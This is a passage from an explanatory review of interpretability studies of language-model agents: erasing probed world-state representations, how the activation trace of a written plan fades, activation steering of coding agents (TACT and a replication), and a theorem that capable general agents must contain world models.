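where β is a learned number. The probe's AUROC was well above 0.5 and stayed about the same from 0 to 32 demonstrations. Better answers therefore didn't come from a grid that was easier to decode.

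To test whether the models used the grid, the researchers erased it from the activations at every layer:

h_new = h − Π(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average over all the fruits, and Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the probe's plane. The edit therefore removes what distinguishes one fruit from another in that plane. Some information about the grid could survive outside the first plane, so they retrained the probe and erased again, 20 times in all. As a control, they removed equally large components from random directions.

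Relative to the control, erasing the grid lowered the probability of the correct answer more with demonstrations than without them. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model use the representation more, though still only partially. The matched control makes this good evidence, but the measure tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss a model that used the grid to move in the wrong direction. Measuring the change in all the answer probabilities would catch such cases.

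The researchers also found that demonstrations shift the activations almost at right angles to the probe's plane. A random shift would do the same, because in a space with 2,560 dimensions, the size of Qwen3-4B's vectors, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 88° with any given plane. Probes trained with demonstrations failed to decode the grid without them, which is better evidence that the representation moved.

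Demonstrations also improved results on Othello, the ARC-AGI puzzles, and web tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded website interactions. The main erasure test covered only the hidden grids, so these improvements could have other causes. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that even on the grids, some of the gain comes from shortcuts, such as ruling out candidate answers. The grids also never change, and the model takes no actions that affect what it sees next. Still, an agent that ignores a represented fact under one prompt may use it under another, so a test of whether the agent uses a fact should keep the agent's normal prompt.

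### How quickly the trace of a plan fades

Agents often write a plan near the start of a task. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long that plan continues to affect the activations in ALFWorld. They asked the agent for a plan before its second action and let it continue. They then replayed the same thoughts, actions and observations without the request or the plan, and compared the activations in the two versions at the last token before each action:

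contrast = 1 − cosine similarity

A contrast of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Model | Tasks | First action after the plan | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 0.453 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 0.382 | 0.068 |

The contrast fell by a factor of 4.1 in the larger model and 5.6 in the smaller one. In Qwen3-32B, which reasons before acting, the contrast grew to about 0.13 in later steps, but this exploratory test covered only 15 tasks.

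The contrast could fall because the activations no longer contain the plan's content, or because newer text accounts for more of the vector while the plan remains available. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The contrast could also fall without either change, because the agent's later thoughts may repeat parts of the plan and the replay without the plan includes those thoughts. The histories with and without the plan also differ in length. Mehta and Datta point out these problems and say that a low contrast doesn't mean the model has forgotten the plan.

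The influence can also be large when the contrast is small, because a slight shift in the right direction may be enough to change an action. The researchers discarded the actions that the replay produced at each step. Comparing them with the original actions would have measured the influence of the plan exchange more directly. A further experiment could test the plan's content by using a probe to track a specific part of it, such as the next object to fetch, and then making an edit that replaces that object with another.

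Attempts to restore the plan had little effect. Repeatedly putting the plan text back into the transcript didn't help on 30 ALFWorld tasks. Steering along the measured direction changed the success rate from 54.7% to 56.0% across five sets of runs. The rate rose by 8.9 points in the first three sets but fell by 10.0 in the last two.

In a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages. When it also kept the plan, it succeeded in 20.7%. The agent seems to need much more of its history than just the plan, perhaps because the lost observations recorded where things were and what the agent had already done.

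### Steering a coding agent's behaviour

Steering had clearer effects in *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but it targeted coding agents' behaviour rather than their representations of world state. *TACT* labelled steps as "overthinking" when the agent kept reasoning about information it already had, and as "overacting" when it issued commands without taking in recent results. Two directions in the activations separated these steps from well-balanced ones with an AUROC of about 0.9. When an agent's activations moved too far along either direction, TACT shifted them back. This raised the average share of solved tasks by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points for Gemma 4 26B, and reduced the number of steps by up to 26%.

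Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt the method from its description. They steered 10 of Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers and tested two versions. If z is the agent's position along a direction, in standard deviations from the average, and k is the allowed limit, then

- Cap: z_new = clip(z, −k, k)
- Gate: z_new = z + λ(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

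where clip moves any value outside the limits to the nearest limit. With z = 3 and k = 2, Cap gives 2. Gate gives 2.5 if λ is 0.5, and 1.5 if λ is 1.5.

| Steering | SWE-bench Verified, % solved | Terminal-Bench 2.0, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 28.1 |
| Cap | 62.0 | 32.6 |
| Gate | 57.0 | 30.3 |

The improvements agree with the original result, but Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Cap's gain there is four tasks. Luan and colleagues also didn't compare the method with random directions of the same size.

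Even with that control, TACT wouldn't show that a coding agent uses a representation of its program, because an agent can reason for too long with either a correct or an incorrect representation. A test of world state would need to change the agent's representation of a specific fact, such as whether the last edit fixed a bug, and check whether the agent submits its work or keeps debugging.

### Why capable agents must have a world model

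In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. They define this as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. It must also be competent at goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, where n is greater than 1, including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate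 P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 when a perfect agent (δ = 0) is given goals of up to 51 steps. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the same bound requires goals of up to 101 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose that a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in ten attempts, or more than k times. "More than" is the better choice when k = 6, with a 65% chance of success, but "at most" is better when k = 7, with a 62% chance. A good agent therefore switches goals between k = 6 and k = 7, and from that switch we can infer that the probability is near 0.7.

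Richens and colleagues also prove that longer goals are essential, because the choices of an agent with only immediate goals may contain no information about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

This world model is derived from the agent's choices across many goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that any layer or token contains it. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's conditions without any activations to probe. The model also describes how states change, whereas most probes are trained to decode the current state, which the theorem assumes the agent can already observe. Richens and colleagues note that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

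Most language-model agents don't meet the conditions, because they see only part of their environment and can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses partial observability.

Richens and colleagues also warn that using editing tests to prove an agent has a world model can be circular. Expecting the agent to act sensibly after its represented state is edited already assumes that the agent understands how such changes affect the world. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower finding that a particular activation affects a particular action.
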